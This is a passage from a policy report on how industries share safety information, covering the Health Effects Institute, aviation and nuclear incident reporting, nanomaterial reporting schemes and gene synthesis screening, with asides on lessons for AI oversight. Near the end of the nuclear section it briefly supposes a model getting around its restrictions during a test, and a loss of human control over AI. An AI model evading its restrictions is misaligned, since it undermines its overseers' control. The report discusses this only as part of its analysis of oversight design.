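The report appeared in July 2000, too late to influence the limits the EPA had set three years earlier, though the institute had timed it to inform the agency's next review. It weakened the complaint that nobody independent had checked the science, but it didn't end the argument about secrecy. Harvard Magazine (2018) noted that Scott Pruitt, then head of the EPA, had raised the issue again. By then another group of Harvard-affiliated researchers had studied Medicare records, which are much easier for outsiders to obtain, and found that fine particles raised death rates even at levels below the national limit.

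In 2024 the EPA lowered the annual limit from 12 to 9 µg/m³. If the relationships in the reanalysis hold at such low levels, a cut of 3 µg/m³ would lower the death rate by about 2% based on the American Cancer Society figures and 4% based on the Six Cities figures. The three large studies of low-level exposure were meant to test whether they do. Greenbaum said in 2022 that those studies were central to decisions in the United States and Europe.

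Kentucky, industry groups and others challenged the new limit in court. In November 2025 the EPA, now under the Trump administration, asked the judges to strike down its own rule. According to Utility Dive, the agency argued that it had exceeded its legal authority and had unreasonably ignored costs. Neither argument depends on the health research being wrong. The D.C. Circuit rejected both in June 2026 in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency*. According to Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA’s 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, the ruling stopped the agency from dropping the limit without going through the normal process for changing a rule.

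### Limits, and the institute's position in 2026

Sponsors help to choose the institute's research subjects, though not its individual projects. The institute works to five-year plans, and its staff spent more than a year consulting sponsors, other officials and companies, researchers and non-governmental organisations on the plan for 2025 to 2030. Each of the two main sponsors can be expected to stop the other from pushing its favourite subjects too far. They are less likely to press for a question that would embarrass both, such as whether the EPA had approved a harmful technology at the industry's request.

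The separation also looks less strict outside the core programme. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* lists people from ExxonMobil, the American Petroleum Institute and the EPA, all of which fund the institute, among the year's peer reviewers for its energy programme. Other reviewers came from universities and state agencies, and the list doesn't show what each person reviewed or how much their comments counted.

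This kind of research is also slow. More than three years passed between Harvard's request and the published reanalysis of two existing studies. That wait was tolerable for a pollutant that people had breathed for generations. An AI company might replace its leading model several times in three years, so findings about the first one could arrive too late to affect how anyone used it. The institute can change course within a plan, and it added several studies on Covid-19 that were not in its previous plan, but careful selection and review will always take time.

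Either payer can also cut its contribution. The EPA awarded the institute $25 million for 2015 to 2020, or about $5 million a year, according to the EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018). The agency's grant for the air pollution programme fell from $4.3 million in the year to June 2024 to $2.2 million the year after, while industry contributions stayed at about $5.3 million. The EPA's share of the two combined fell from 45% to 30%.

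The agency paid the institute more in total than the year before, because its contracts for energy research more than doubled, to $5.1 million. But that money was for studying oil and gas sites, so it didn't restore the balance in the programme on air pollution and health. The institute spent $2.5 million more than it took in, and its net assets fell to $5.9 million. Two more years with the same deficit would leave it with less than $1 million. It published 17 major reports in 2025, still had 19 vehicle and engine makers as sponsors, and was looking for new funders.

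The regulator may also be losing interest in the findings. Feldscher (2026) reported in January, in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, that the agency would stop putting a money value on better health when it sets pollution limits. Research on how many people a pollutant harms has less influence on a regulator that leaves those benefits out of its calculations.

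Some people have proposed a pooled fund for AI assessments. It could copy the institute's committees and publication rules fairly easily, but the 1977 law would be harder to reproduce. Car makers had to test their products and answer to a regulator that could set limits on them, so they had a reason to want evidence that both sides accepted. An AI company without such a duty could leave the fund as soon as a study hurt it.

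AI researchers would also depend on the companies for access to models, whereas scientists can measure the air and count deaths without a car maker's permission. The 1998 agreement shows that outsiders can check confidential data without publishing it, but that data belonged to a university and a charity that had asked for the check.

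## Aviation and nuclear power: sharing reports of accidents and near-accidents

Airlines and nuclear power companies regularly tell regulators, and each other, about their mistakes. In the United States, each industry began doing this in earnest after an accident that might not have happened if one company had known what another had learned. People report their errors more readily if they expect leniency and secrecy, so both industries had to decide how much of each to offer.

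### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 was approaching Dulles airport near Washington in cloud. The crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early and hit a mountaintop, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier. According to *Early Warning*, a paper on incident reporting, the United crew had good weather and could see the mountain.

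United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached the TWA crew. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) notes that no system existed for passing such details to pilots at other airlines. *Secret is safe*, an article from AOPA, an American pilots' association, gives a slightly different account, in which United did report the incident but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, did not know what to do with the information.

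The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. Less than four months later, it agreed that the space agency NASA, which also does aviation research, should receive the reports instead. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains that the FAA expected to learn more this way because NASA could keep the reporters anonymous. Unlike the FAA, NASA cannot fine pilots or suspend their licences. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976, with FAA funding.

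Anyone can send NASA a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The sender's name and contact details go on a strip of the form, which NASA stamps with the time and returns without keeping a copy. Analysts then remove anything else that could identify the people involved. In the public database, for example, the airport becomes "ZZZ". The FAA has promised not to ask for the reports, and a federal regulation bars it from using them to punish anyone unless they concern a crime or an accident. NASA passes those reports to the authorities with the names left in.

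Keeping a report secret does not protect a pilot if the FAA learns of the mistake another way, such as from a controller. The FAA may still find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspension if the pilot reported the event to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or of when the pilot knew or should have known about it. The strip that NASA returns to the pilot is proof of timely reporting. The violation must also have been accidental, and the FAA must not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or cases that show a pilot to be unqualified.

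This is non-punitive reporting, in which people who report their own errors escape some or all penalties. The deadline gives pilots a reason to report a mistake before they know whether anyone noticed it, and the exceptions prevent reckless pilots from gaining immunity by filing a report. When the FAA proposed changing the arrangement in 1979, the president of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association defended it, telling Congress that removing the immunity would mean "a return to ignorance".

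NASA had received more than 2.3 million reports by April 2026 and had issued about 8,150 hazard alerts, roughly one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it received 8,846 reports, more than half of them from airline and air-taxi pilots, and issued 36 alerts. Most reports lead to no alert, but nobody can tell in advance which ones will matter. The reports also contributed to a 1981 rule against unnecessary conversation in the cockpit at critical moments. They cannot show how common a hazard is, because people choose whether to report it.

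### Pooled airline data and the fall in deaths

In the late 1990s the FAA began setting up similar voluntary programmes in which airline staff report to the regulator itself. The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes a crew that in 2017 landed on a taxiway instead of a runway at an airport without a control tower. The crew reported the mistake and said they had seen only the taxiway lights. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, and the outage could have confused the next crew too.

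The FAA and the aviation industry formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team in 1997 to look for risks before they caused accidents. About ten years later they began pooling safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system. By 2018, 46 scheduled airlines and five manufacturers took part, and the data came from operators responsible for 99% of American airline operations. The system draws on voluntary reports and on programmes in which airlines analyse recordings from ordinary flights.

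Analysts used the pooled data, for example, to study an alarm that warns pilots when they fly too close to the ground. Voluntary reports suggested that it sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take it less seriously. The analysts worked out what was causing the false alarms, and the safety team adopted two changes that reduced them. An airline with only a few such reports might have attributed them to individual pilots.

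Airlines volunteer the data, but FAA inspectors check whether each airline has considered the risks that the pooled data reveals, and they can increase surveillance of an airline that has not. An airline that admits its pilots strayed into restricted airspace, for example, may escape punishment, but inspectors will look more closely at its training. Since March 2018 every scheduled American airline has also had to run a safety management system, with a named executive accountable for safety and a confidential way for employees to raise concerns.

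The FAA reports that the risk of death in American commercial aviation fell by 83% from 1998 to 2008. It credits the safety team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities", and does not estimate how much each contributed. The large pooled database can explain little of this fall, because it began only around the end of the period. NASA's reporting system had been running for more than 20 years by 1998.

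Flying has also become safer in the rest of the world. Arnold Barnett and a colleague estimate, according to MIT's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight falls by about 7% a year. If the American risk had been 100 in 1998 and had followed that trend, by 2008 it would have been

100 × 0.93^10 ≈ 48.

It actually fell to 17. The difference between 48 and 17 would be due to sharing and everything else particular to the United States. The comparison is rough, since the two sources may measure risk differently and one large crash can change the American figure a great deal. Other countries also adopted reporting schemes, so sharing may have contributed to the worldwide trend too.

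Another reason for caution is that the worldwide risk of dying on a flight was already halving about every ten years before the newer American schemes existed. It was one death per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 and, as MIT News reports, one per 1.3 million in 1988–1997. Sharing probably helped, because people can trace specific fixes to specific reports, but NASA itself calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable".

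### The Boeing 737 MAX and delegated certification

Less than three months after the FAA published its 2018 account, a Boeing 737 MAX flown by the Indonesian airline Lion Air crashed into the sea. Another MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and the two accidents killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from a single sensor made new flight-control software push the nose down repeatedly. The day before the first crash, a different crew had experienced the same fault on the same aircraft and recovered, but their written report left out much of what had happened.

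American law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's own employees to check and approve parts of a new design on the agency's behalf. The FAA could not easily hire as many specialists as Boeing has, and the employees who know a design best may be the first to spot its faults. But they depend on the manufacturer for their pay and promotion.

The FAA left much of the review of the MAX's new software to Boeing. A committee of the House of Representatives reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond to a simulated failure of the software, although the safety analysis assumed that pilots would need only four. Boeing did not tell the FAA, even though some of its employees who were authorised to act for the agency knew of the test. In January 2021 Boeing admitted, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA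 about the software. As a result, the manuals for US airlines did not mention the software.

When airlines share data, the FAA decides how to respond. Under delegated certification, a manufacturer's employees make some decisions on the FAA's behalf, and the FAA may never see the evidence. Airline reports are a poor substitute for an independent check of the design, because pilots can report only the problems they meet after an aircraft enters service. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020 but did not end the practice.

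### The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations

In March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the reactor core melted. Operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had made much the same mistake 18 months earlier, when a similar valve stuck open, but their reactor was running at low power and came to no serious harm. Nobody had passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

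American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation, later that year. Every company that operates a nuclear plant in the United States belongs to it. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, described one of INPO's main programmes in *Critical Mass Energy Project v. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1992). INPO collects and analyses reports of significant events at nuclear plants, including frank comments from employees, and sends the results to its members and to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates the industry.

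INPO also sends teams to each plant to assess how well it is run. The teams include staff from other utilities, who watch operators and maintenance crews at work. INPO then presents its findings to the utility's chief executive in a private meeting and gives the plant a confidential rating, with 5 as the worst. Joseph Rees, a political scientist who studied INPO in the early 1990s, described an annual meeting where its president showed the ratings to the assembled chief executives, so an executive with a badly run plant had to face others whose businesses that plant endangered.

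Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual owned by the utilities, also considers the ratings when it sets premiums, so a poorly run plant costs more to insure. Because the members share one another's losses, each has a financial reason to want the others' plants inspected. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90% while each plant has produced more energy, and gives insurers much of the credit. But the NRC oversaw the plants throughout, so the fall does not show what insurers or INPO would have achieved without a regulator.

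### Peach Bottom

INPO had difficulty getting Peach Bottom, a nuclear plant that the Philadelphia Electric Company ran in Pennsylvania, to improve. INPO's president, Zack Pate, set out the history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988. The company's president forwarded Pate's letter to the NRC and wrote in a covering letter that it raised "no new substantive issues" (Austin, 1988).

INPO had found clear signs of decline in December 1984, and it told the company's top two executives about weak supervision and low standards. It returned a year later, sooner than usual, and gave the plant the lowest rating. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards were "unacceptably low". In April 1986 he met the two executives in private to discuss a recent mistake with the control rods, which regulate the nuclear reaction. INPO's network had already shared lessons from similar mistakes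 at other plants, but Philadelphia Electric had not trained its operators on them.

The regulator, the NRC, had also noticed problems. It fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of errors by licensed operators, and its chairman met the chief executive privately that November. INPO raised the rating by one step that autumn because some things had improved. On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on duty. NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) explains that the commission no longer had reasonable assurance that the company would run the plant safely.

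INPO's visiting teams had seen poor supervision, but six engineers from General Electric exposed the sleeping. The company had hired them to work alongside the operators and make them more professional. The engineers complained to management without success and then told the NRC. When INPO later asked for the company's internal investigation, the company at first refused. Interviews from the investigation described one occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep, as well as video games and rubber-band fights.

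Philadelphia Electric blamed the operators and reorganised its management, but INPO thought the trouble started with senior management. In August 1987 Pate told a committee of the board that the company's recovery plan might well satisfy the NRC, but that the improvements were unlikely to last. That autumn INPO again gave the plant its lowest rating. At the meeting to discuss the findings, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was bringing up all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

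In his January letter, Pate called the operators' conduct "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation" and said that no one in the corporate organisation appeared to have been held to account. INPO asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's other owners and the heads of the NRC, and Pate provided copies for every member of the board. According to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019), the president who had forwarded the letter resigned on 3 February, five days after the date on his covering letter. NRC's *Meeting Summary* (1988) records that by April the company had a new chief executive, who accepted that the shutdown had been necessary.

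INPO diagnosed the problem early and kept pressing the company after it offered an easy explanation. But INPO had warned the executives in private for more than two years before the shutdown, while people living near the plant could not see INPO's ratings. Only the NRC could force the reactors to shut down, though INPO could embarrass a chief executive. INPO's criticism had much more influence once the plant was shut and the company needed permission to restart it.

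### Candour and public scrutiny

In 1984 a campaign group, the Critical Mass Energy Project, asked the NRC for INPO's reports on significant events. INPO had been giving them to the NRC voluntarily, on condition that the NRC not share them without INPO's consent. The NRC refused the request, and the group sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public access to government records but exempts confidential business information.

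INPO and the NRC argued that plant employees would be less frank if outsiders could read what they said. The group had a good argument too, because the public cannot judge whether a regulator acted on a warning if the warning is secret. The NRC also had general authority to demand such information, so it was accepting secrecy in exchange for reports that it could have required.

The courts disagreed about this for years. Under a test from 1974, business information was confidential if releasing it would probably make it harder for the government to get such information in future, or would seriously harm the supplier's competitive position. A district court ruled for the NRC twice, but appeal judges overturned it both times because they wanted better evidence of harm. In 1992 the full D.C. Circuit decided for the NRC by seven votes to four. It kept the old test for information that companies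 must provide, but held that the government can withhold information given voluntarily if the supplier would not normally make it public. According to the Department of Justice's *New Leading Case Under Exemption 4* (1992), the reports might have failed the old test.

After 1992, companies could often keep more information secret by volunteering it than by waiting for the government to demand it. This gave them a reason to cooperate, but also a reason to prefer voluntary schemes to laws that required reporting.

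The Supreme Court removed that difference in 2019, in a case about a newspaper's request for figures on how much individual shops took in food stamps. A grocers' trade group wanted to keep the figures private. The court rejected the requirement to show serious competitive harm and ruled that business information is confidential at least when the owner keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy, whether or not the owner had to provide it. The Department of Justice's *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling* notes that the court left open whether the assurance is always necessary. The law firm Crowell & Moring reports that some lower courts have since declined to require one in every case.

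Three justices thought this went too far. Justice Breyer, whose opinion appears in the Department of Justice's *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), would have let the government withhold information only if releasing it would genuinely harm the owner's business, not just cause embarrassment. He objected that people use the law to examine how officials deal with companies, so officials and companies should not be able to block a request simply by agreeing to keep the information secret.

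The 2019 ruling makes secrecy easier, but it also weakens one argument against mandatory reporting. A regulator that wants frank reports no longer has to make them voluntary to keep them private. It could require them and promise confidentiality, though nobody can force employees to be as frank as they would be in a voluntary report.

Aviation has partly resolved the conflict. NASA publishes many accounts of what went wrong but hides who made the mistake, so outsiders can study the hazards but can't punish the reporter. Anonymity is easier to protect in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft into similar airports. There are so few nuclear plants that a detailed account of an unusual failure could easily reveal where it happened. An independent body could still publish summaries, or report how many serious warnings a regulator received and how many it acted on.

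### Why sharing paid, and when it might not

Nuclear utilities had good reason to worry about one another's safety. Trout argues that the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned the public against nuclear power for a generation, which hurt companies that had done nothing wrong. A utility could still leave improving safety to the others, but INPO made that uncomfortable by showing the chief executives which companies' plants were lagging. Airlines have a more immediate common interest, because they fly the same types of aircraft on the same routes, and a hazard that nearly causes an accident at one airline may cause one at another.

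Both industries also had a regulator that companies and their staff could not ignore. The promise of a waived penalty gives pilots little reason to report if nobody imposes penalties, and a utility can tolerate a bad rating for years if no one will shut its plant. British and American regulators applied much less pressure when they asked companies to report voluntarily on nanomaterials, and few companies did.

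Sharing also worked because mistakes were common and most did no harm. Suppose that a badly worded instruction gets crews into trouble now and then, that a share q of these events ends in a crash, and that crews report a share r of the others. The chance that at least one report arrives before the first crash is

(1 − q)r / ((1 − q)r + q).

If one dangerous event in 20 ends in a crash and crews report half of the near misses, the chance that a near miss is reported before the first crash is 0.475/0.525, or about 90%. If crews report only one near miss in ten, the chance falls to about 66%, which is why it matters so much whether pilots fear punishment. If half of all events end in disaster and people still report half of the rest, the chance is only 33%, and even perfect reporting would raise it only to 50%. The chance of preventing the first disaster is lower in every case, because someone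 must also recognise the warning and act on it in time.

A rare or unprecedented harm would therefore most obviously lack near misses. The first serious event might be the catastrophe itself, or people might not recognise a milder event as a warning because they had never seen what it could lead to. A strong regulator would also be harder to arrange. The government can create one before any disaster, but the regulator might not know which rules to write or which events to ask about. The companies would still share an interest in preventing the disaster, though no company could lose more than its own value.

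Trout is more optimistic about what people can learn from little data. Nuclear insurers in the 1970s estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in every 400 reactor-years (years of operation by one reactor), which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one in every 20,000. At the insurers' rate, 100 reactors would have an incident about every four years, often enough for the industry to learn from and for an insurer to correct its prices. A loss of human control over AI might come without such a series of smaller losses. Reports of AI incidents would help most with dangers that first appear in a milder form, as when a model gets around its restrictions during a test but does no damage.

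## Nanomaterials: voluntary reporting that few companies joined

In the 2000s, companies began to use engineered nanomaterials in products such as cosmetics and plastics. Regulators in Britain and the United States asked them to report voluntarily on what they were making, but only a few dozen companies took part in the two countries combined. Pilots who report a mistake get some protection from penalties, but these companies got none for reporting and risked nothing by staying silent.

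Nanomaterials usually have at least one dimension between 1 and 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). Chemical reactions take place at the surface of a material, and small particles have far more surface for their weight. A cube one centimetre across has a surface area of 6 square centimetres, but the same material cut into cubes 10 nanometres across has a surface area of 600 square metres. A substance that is safe in lumps may therefore behave differently as nanoparticles in the lungs or in a river, though it may still be harmless.

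Regulators lacked basic facts about nanomaterials. The British environment department, Defra (2006), acknowledged that there was very little evidence on their risks, which made it hard to tell whether existing rules were adequate. In the United States, companies must notify the EPA before they make a new chemical, but the agency identifies chemicals by molecular structure, regardless of particle size. A company could therefore switch from ordinary titanium dioxide to particles 10 nanometres across without notifying the agency. The EPA knew of no complete list of the nanomaterials on sale.

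### The British scheme

Defra opened its Voluntary Reporting Scheme in September 2006 and ran it for two years. It asked manufacturers, importers, users and researchers for data on nanomaterials that were "free", meaning not fixed inside a solid, and had at least two dimensions of up to 200 nanometres. The form was long, but participants could leave parts of it blank. Defra set no minimum quantity and did not ask for new animal tests.

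Companies worried that rivals would learn their secrets. Defra promised to keep data confidential unless the owner agreed to release them, and to publish only general summaries every three months. If someone requested the data under freedom of information law, Defra would consult the company, but it did not guarantee secrecy.

Some respondents to Defra's consultation wanted reporting to be compulsory from the start. The government replied that it did not yet have enough evidence to justify this. But the scheme was supposed to help supply that evidence, so companies that feared regulation could help to postpone it by not taking part. The government could get some of the missing science from public research, but not information about what each company was making.

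The lawyer Lynn Bergeson (2007) reported in *Few Submissions Made Under UK's Voluntary Reporting Scheme* that Defra had received six submissions by April 2007 and believed more were coming. A government advisory committee recommended clearer guidance that summer, but few more submissions arrived. The scheme closed with 11, nine from industry and two from universities. Fifteen companies and trade associations had answered the consultation about the scheme, more than reported under it.

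### The American scheme

The EPA launched its Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program in January 2008. In the basic part, the agency asked companies for what they knew, or could reasonably find out, about each material's properties, hazards, uses and likely exposures, and about how they managed the risks. In the in-depth part, it asked them to work with it on new tests. EPA's launch notice, *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program* (2008), estimated that a basic response would take about 154 hours a year and an in-depth one about 2,500.

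The EPA applied its usual rules for confidential business information. Companies could mark data as confidential and supply a censored copy for the public, and the agency would share confidential data with other governments only if the company agreed. Many companies used this protection, and two kept their names off the public list of participants.

In its paperwork estimate, the EPA assumed 240 basic responses and 15 in-depth ones. By the July 2008 target date, 16 companies and trade associations had reported on 91 materials. *Soft Law Oversight Mechanisms for Nanotechnology* (Abbott, Marchant and Corley, 2012) gives the final count as 31 companies and 132 materials. Only four companies joined the in-depth part, all to study carbon nanotubes or carbon nanoparticles.

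The numbers were low even though the EPA had contacted more than 150 companies and 11 trade associations and promoted the scheme at over 30 meetings. The agency said the estimate was a maximum needed for paperwork rules, not a target. The American Chemistry Council, a trade association, told Chemistry World that it had warned in 2007 that the figures were too high, and that the EPA now expected about 100 materials. The basic part of the scheme did well against that lower figure.

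EPA's *Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program Interim Report* (2009) estimated that companies had not reported about 90% of the different nanomaterials likely to be on the market. If different sizes and shapes of the same chemical are counted as one, the missing share was nearly two thirds. The report reached these figures by comparing what companies had submitted with two public lists, one of nanomaterials for sale and one of consumer products said to contain them. The figures may be too high because the lists included foreign suppliers and products that other laws cover, such as cosmetics. But the lists also missed products whose makers did not advertise the nanomaterials in them.

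The reports also lacked much of the information regulators most needed. Most described a material's properties and uses, but very few included studies of its toxicity or of what happens to it in the environment. The EPA could not be sure that participants had reported every material they made.

Halfway through, the agency still considered the scheme a success because it had learned things it could not otherwise have learned within a year. For example, the reports covered 12 of the 14 nanomaterials that an international testing programme had chosen as representative. The information was useful for deciding what to study next, but a poor basis for judging whether the materials on sale were safe.

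### DuPont's framework

The chemical company DuPont and the campaign group Environmental Defense, now called the Environmental Defense Fund, took a different approach. They began working together in 2005, after their leaders jointly wrote a newspaper article calling for nanotechnology to be developed safely, and published the Nano Risk Framework in June 2007. It sets out six steps for a company to follow:

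1. Describe the material and its intended use.
2. Profile its properties, hazards and exposures from manufacture to disposal.
3. Evaluate the risks.
4. Assess ways to manage them.
5. Decide what to do, record the reasons and act.
6. Review the decision as new information arrives.

Companies that follow the framework must also say where they lack data and how they dealt with the gaps. DuPont applied it to several of its own materials, including a form of iron for cleaning up pollution. Instrument Business Outlook's *Nanotechnology* reported that DuPont put off testing the project because it did not know enough about some of the risks. The delay suggests that DuPont was not using the framework only for good publicity.

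People had downloaded the framework about 10,000 times by March 2011, and the International Organization for Standardization based a standard on it that year. But Abbott and colleagues found little public information on whether companies used it or what difference it made, and critics thought it too demanding for small firms. The framework gave willing companies a good method, but a company can complete all six steps without telling a regulator anything. The two government schemes, by contrast, were meant to find out what the whole industry was doing.

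### Why companies stayed out

Abbott and colleagues based their explanation largely on talks by people in industry and government at a 2011 conference. Many companies had apparently concluded that reporting would bring few benefits and might attract attention from regulators, activists and journalists. These companies did not know how the EPA would use the data, especially data from the in-depth part. Some were unsure whether their products counted as nanotechnology, and others did not want the label. The American Chemistry Council also blamed uncertainty about what participants would be committing to.

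The work itself was a smaller obstacle for large companies. The EPA later costed compulsory reporting at about $77 an hour. At that rate, a basic response would cost

154 × $77 ≈ $12,000

and an in-depth one about $190,000. DuPont or General Electric, which both took part, could easily afford the first figure, but a start-up might not see the point of spending it.

The EPA offered participants little in return, only feedback and a mention on its website. Two commenters had asked the agency not to penalize companies that discovered, by taking part, that they should have notified it about a new chemical. Others had asked it to exempt participants from future reporting rules. The agency refused both requests. It then identified 18 reported materials that might legally count as new chemicals, some of them still in research, and followed up with several companies that should have filed notices.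 This was reasonable enforcement, but it meant that a company could get into trouble by volunteering.

Industry as a whole had more reason to cooperate. The law firm WilmerHale (2008) told companies that they had a common interest in the scheme's success, because better data would give the EPA a sounder basis for any rules. A strong response might also have persuaded the agency that it didn't need compulsory reporting. But companies that stayed out would share any such benefits, and one more report would hardly affect the outcome.

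Nobody had a list of the companies that made nanomaterials, so a company that ignored the EPA's invitation looked the same as one that had never handled a nanomaterial. This prevented the chain of disclosure that can occur in some markets, where buyers know that every seller has test results and suspect the sellers who do not publish them. In those markets, the sellers with the best results publish first. That makes the rest look worse, so the next best publish too, until only the sellers with the worst results have a reason to keep quiet.

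Voluntary reporting therefore tends to select the companies with the least to hide. Suppose that 100 companies make nanomaterials and 20 of them have worrying test results. If one in five of the other 80 reports, but only one in 20 of those with worrying results does, the regulator receives

80 × 0.20 + 20 × 0.05 = 16 + 1 = 17 reports.

Only one of the 17 reports, or about 6%, contains worrying results, although 20% of the companies have them. Doubling both reporting rates would give the regulator 34 reports, but still only about 6% would contain worrying results. Recruiting more volunteers corrects the bias only if it brings in the companies with the strongest reasons to refuse.

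Neither scheme proved that this happened. So few participants supplied toxicity data that nobody could compare them with the rest, and many companies may have had no results to hide because they had never run the tests. The American participants included large firms such as BASF and Dow, which may have joined because they had specialist staff and already dealt with the EPA. A regulator who has only the reports cannot tell which of these explanations is right. Denison (2009), in *Nano reporting goes mandatory*, complained on behalf of the Environmental Defense Fund that governments could not judge how complete or selective their data were.

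### Compulsory reporting in France and the United States

Other governments had watched the two schemes, and by early 2009 several were planning to require reports. In January France proposed that anyone who made, imported or sold nanoparticles should regularly declare their identity, quantity and use. The identities and uses would be public unless disclosing them might harm national defence. California ordered companies and laboratories that handled carbon nanotubes to submit data within a year, and Canada was preparing a compulsory survey.

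The French register opened in 2013. It requires an annual declaration from anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanomaterial, and it received more than 3,000 declarations in its first year. That figure is not directly comparable with Defra's 11 submissions, because one company may file many declarations and several companies in a supply chain may declare the same material. But the gap is too large to be explained by repeat declarations. The declarations also included quantities, which regulators need to estimate how much of a material people might be exposed to.

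The United States took longer. The EPA proposed a rule in 2015, and it took effect in August 2017, more than nine years after the voluntary scheme began. EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) requires companies to report much the same information as the basic part of that scheme, including production volumes and any health and safety data they have. Companies had a year to report on the materials they had handled in the previous three years. According to Crowell & Moring's *EPA Issues New Reporting Rule for Nanoscale Materials*, they must normally report a new material at least 135 days before they start making it, which gives the agency some time to consider the risks before the material reaches the market.

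The rule also excused participants in the voluntary scheme from reporting the same information again, which was part of the exemption that commenters had requested before the scheme began. If the EPA had promised this at the start, companies that expected regulation would have had a reason to join.

Compulsory reporting still left gaps. The American rule exempts small companies, although the EPA had earlier noted that many nanotechnology businesses were small or medium-sized. The agency decided not to publish an inventory of nanomaterials, though it releases the non-confidential parts of reports. The rule requires companies to report only what they know or can reasonably find out, so a company that has never tested a material for toxicity can comply without testing it.

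## Gene synthesis: companies that screen orders for dangerous sequences

Gene synthesis companies make DNA to order. Since 2009 the largest have checked what customers order and who the customers are, to avoid supplying someone who wants to start a pandemic. They began before the US government issued any guidance on this, and many now want the law to make their competitors do the same.

### What the companies sell and check

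Scientists can order genes online and receive the DNA by post. They use it to develop medicines and improve crops. Roughly 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, about a third of them in China, a quarter in the United States and 11% in the European Union. The count comes from IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy paper by staff of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Some laboratories also own benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA on site.

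A virus is little more than genetic code in a protein shell, and scientists can build some viruses from synthetic DNA without a natural sample. Microbiologists first did this with the poliovirus genome in 2002, for about $300,000. The same genetic material would now cost less than $1,000. Making a weapon would still take a lot of skill, and IFP's writers know of no case of anyone using synthetic DNA to build one. AI may lower the skill required. In an eight-week trial with 153 novices, which Sentinel Bio helped to fund, language models from mid-2025 gave no substantial help with the full set of laboratory tasks, but novices who had them did better on 16 of 17 individual tasks.

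Companies check both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins, and an expert looks at any match. A match does not prove bad intent, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a virus. The company also checks who the buyer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA, for example by looking at their institution and publications. It can then fill the order, ask for more information, refuse, or tell the police.

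Free software can do the sequence check, so people's time is the main expense. IFP's paper cites a study in which checking a customer cost $14.04 with a human reviewer and $1.18 with AI assistance, and the AI-assisted check was at least as accurate. A typical gene order costs $70 to $210. For a customer who orders only once, the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost, and the AI-assisted check would add less than 2%.

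### From a shared protocol to federal policy

In 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* had a segment of smallpox DNA delivered to a London flat, which drew attention to the industry, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). In November 2009 Blue Heron Biotechnology, DNA2.0, GENEART, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a protocol for screening every gene order. Together they had about 80% of the market, according to European Biotechnology Science and Industry News' *Gene synthesis companies establish measures to counter bioterrorism* (2009).

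The consortium's founding announcement, IGSC's *World’s Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, mentions more than three years of consultation between the companies and the FBI, the Departments of Homeland Security and State, and European governments. In 2010 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued voluntary guidance that recommended both kinds of check. Officials might have recommended these checks without the companies' help, but they could at least see that large suppliers were already screening every order and staying in business. The consortium, in turn, later updated its protocol to match the guidance.

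The department revised its guidance in 2023, but it was still voluntary. ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* sets out the new recommendations, which cover customers and makers of benchtop machines as well as DNA suppliers. In April 2024, the White House added a financial incentive under President Biden's executive order on AI. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) would require scientists with federal life-science funding to buy from suppliers that screened.

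In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, which left the future of screening uncertain, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The replacement came on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that wants wider screening laws, explains the new policy's terms in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* The policy differs from the earlier measures mainly in who checks the suppliers.

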